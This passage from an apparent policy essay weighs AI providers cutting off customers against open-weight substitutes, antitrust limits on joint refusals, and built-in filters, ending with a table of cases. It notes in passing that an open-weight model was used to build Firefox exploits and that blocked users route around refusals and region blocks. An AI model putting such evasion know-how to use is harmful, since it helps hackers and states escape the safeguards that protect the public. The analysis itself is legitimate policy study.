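A state that loses a hosted model can download one that is a few months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on 3 December 2026 by taking each open-weight model's benchmark score and finding when a public proprietary model first reached it. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A government that distrusts Chinese models therefore has to use a weaker one. The leading developers may also have stronger unreleased models.

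The gap varies with the task. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, but in October it put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months (*Open-weight models*). In its own tests on hacking tasks, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months for a model released in June, compared with six to ten months for earlier ones (*Frontier AI Trends Report*).

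These figures suggest a limit on how long a provider can deny anyone a particular ability. If the recent pattern continues, within about half a year a downloaded model will be able to do what only the best hosted models can do today. The figures do not directly give *q*. Kimi's score is 92% of the leading model's 368, but a propagandist who needs fluent English may lose nothing by switching to it, while a hacker may find that it lacks the one skill they need.

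Older models can already do serious damage. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

American companies have found Chinese models good enough for ordinary business. In November 2026 the chairmen of two congressional committees published an investigation into why companies were adopting them. The main reasons were low cost, easy customisation and performance close to that of the best models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor used them for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

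These companies chose the Chinese models even though nobody had cut them off from American ones, which is fairly good evidence that *q* is high for such work. It is weaker evidence about targeting or espionage. The chairmen also had reason to stress how common the practice is, because they want to discourage it.

The House Homeland Security Committee also warns that replacing these models can take months. Being slow to switch puts any customer at a disadvantage, whichever country its supplier is from. A Chinese developer could also withhold the next version, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

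### Costs of a cut-off

When a provider bans a covert operator, it can no longer see what the operator does next. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) raises this concern about social networks, where bans may drive people to alternatives that nobody monitors closely. The problem is probably more serious with AI, because a model on a private server leaves no record that an outsider can read. This is a reason to delay some bans, though a company that secretly watches users for months starts to resemble an intelligence service.

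Cutoffs also harm legitimate users, especially under a region block. Even if the harm to each person is small, the total may exceed the harm averted, particularly when the excluded country's armed forces have good models of their own. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published figures for either the harm to legitimate users or the harm averted.

The customer may also retaliate, though the two American courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic. Other providers will have noticed how much Anthropic lost by refusing. If they accept terms they would previously have rejected, the dispute will have weakened the limits on military AI that it was meant to protect.

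A state can also look for suppliers that set fewer limits. Israel's military moved much of its cloud computing to two companies that had reportedly given up the right to suspend its service, and the Pentagon turned to developers that accepted its principle of lawful use. The state may then be able to do more than before, because the new supplier allows uses that the first one prohibited. The new supplier may also be less willing to investigate complaints. A provider considering a cut-off should therefore ask who is likely to get the contract next, as well as how much harm its own product is doing.

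### Acting together

Providers could respond to substitution by refusing the same customers. If every company with a hosted model turned away the first propagandist in the table, and the remaining tools restored half of the lost effect, the harm averted would rise from 16.5 to 62.5 units. But if an open-weight model restored 80% of the lost effect, the harm averted would rise only to 28 units. Joint action is most useful where hosted models are well ahead of open-weight ones, as they still seem to be in hacking.

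US antitrust law makes this difficult. A company can usually choose its customers, but an agreement between rivals to refuse one may be an illegal boycott. Sharing the details of a suspicious account is legally much safer, since each company can then decide for itself. OpenAI has done this with Meta, among others.

Even sharing information worries some lawyers. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testified that its members had been cautious about discussing how to detect copying by Chinese developers and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". The government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024, and official advice on a particular plan often takes months, according to the article. Its authors helped shape a bill on the subject, so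 they have a reason to stress the legal obstacles, but they acknowledge that commercial rivalry also hinders cooperation.

U.S. senators from both parties introduced that bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), in July. It would protect companies that share information about listed AI security risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the release or use of a model if they notified the Justice Department beforehand and acted only to reduce one of those risks. In a lawsuit, they would have to prove that they had met both conditions.

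The bill would cover some joint cut-offs better than others. The risks it lists include threats to national security from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and help with cyber weapons, so an agreement to exclude a Russian hacking group might qualify. An agreement to refuse Israel's surveillance data or the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause almost certainly would not, because the list does not include mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The bill is also unclear about boycotts, because it excludes them from the protection for sharing information but does not mention them in the part on joint limits. A court might have to decide whether refusing one customer counts as limiting a model's use.

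Officials have been sceptical of a related proposal to give companies an antitrust exemption so they can slow AI development together. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission questioned the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration later accused them of trying to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Companies also risk private lawsuits. In September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' public statements in favour of a slowdown were an illegal agreement, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

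Most of the competition experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Guidance would be enough for most exchanges about covert accounts, but it would not stop private lawsuits. Neither guidance nor an American statute would bind a competition authority in Europe.

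### Limits built into the service

A provider can keep a customer and still block particular uses with refusals, classifiers and control over where the model runs.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such limits block 30% of the harm in the earlier example. If the customer does not take the blocked requests elsewhere, the limits avert 36 of the 120 units, compared with 16.5 for the cut-off. If it sends those requests to the same substitute after the same delay, the limits avert only about 5. Built-in limits therefore work best on users who are careless or only mildly interested in the prohibited use. A determined intelligence agency will send the blocked work to another model and keep using the service for everything else.

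Their other advantage is that they don't depend on a credible threat. A threat to leave works only if the provider can discover the breach, is willing to lose the revenue, and can convince the customer that replacing it would hurt. Anthropic could not have discovered a breach on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the department had several other suppliers to approach. A filter that the provider runs can block a request without anyone having to confront the customer.

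Built-in limits have weaknesses too. They block innocent requests. A government may demand control over them or, after the Washington appeals court's ruling, treat them as a supply chain risk. They also offer little protection once a state has the model's weights.

For covert operators and ordinary commercial customers, built-in limits probably do more good than the threat of a ban, and providers can use both. For a large military customer, the effect of either depends mostly on who runs the filters. If the customer runs everything itself, neither the limits nor a provider's threat to withdraw will do much beyond delaying the next upgrade.

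### The cases compared

The evidence is generally better on whether customers lost access than on whether anyone was safer as a result.

| Case | Main effect | Strength of the evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and WikiLeaks, 2010 | Brief disruption before a new host took over | Strong | Whether the removal protected anyone named in the cables |
| Facebook and Myanmar's army, 2018 and 2021 | Smaller open audience; covert accounts continued | Moderate, since shutdowns and public distrust also reduced views | Any effect on violence |
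| Amazon and NSO Group, 2021 | Probably cost and delay | Weak | How quickly the spyware's servers moved |
| Starlink near Kherson, 2022 | Denial during a battle, to the country under invasion | Moderate on the loss of service; weaker on who ordered it | How many casualties the failed manoeuvre caused |
| OpenAI's bans on influence operations, since 2024 | Cost, delay and exposure | Strong that some operators returned; weak on the usual result | How many gave up or moved out of sight |
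| Anthropic's ban on Chinese state hackers, 2025 | Interrupted attacks and warned victims | Moderate, and mostly from the company | Whether the group resumed with another model |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's region blocks, since 2024 | Cost for ordinary users; large firms reportedly found ways round | Moderate | How much military or intelligence use the blocks prevented |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Possible delay in searching and transcribing calls | Moderate that the data moved first; weak on operations | Whether the surveillance slowed at all |
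| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Failed bargaining, then replacement in about seven months | Strong | Whether the new suppliers' models do what Anthropic prohibited |
| US sanctions and the court's prosecutor, 2025 | Cost, and a move to a Swiss email service | Strong on the lost account; weak on who closed it | How much the lost mailbox slowed investigations |
| Microsoft and Nayara Energy, 2025 | Less than two weeks of disruption | Strong | Whether it put any pressure on Russia |
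| US order on Fable 5, 2026 | Denial to all users for 19 days; concessions from Anthropic | Strong on access; weak on harm averted | Whether anyone would have used the bypass to cause damage |
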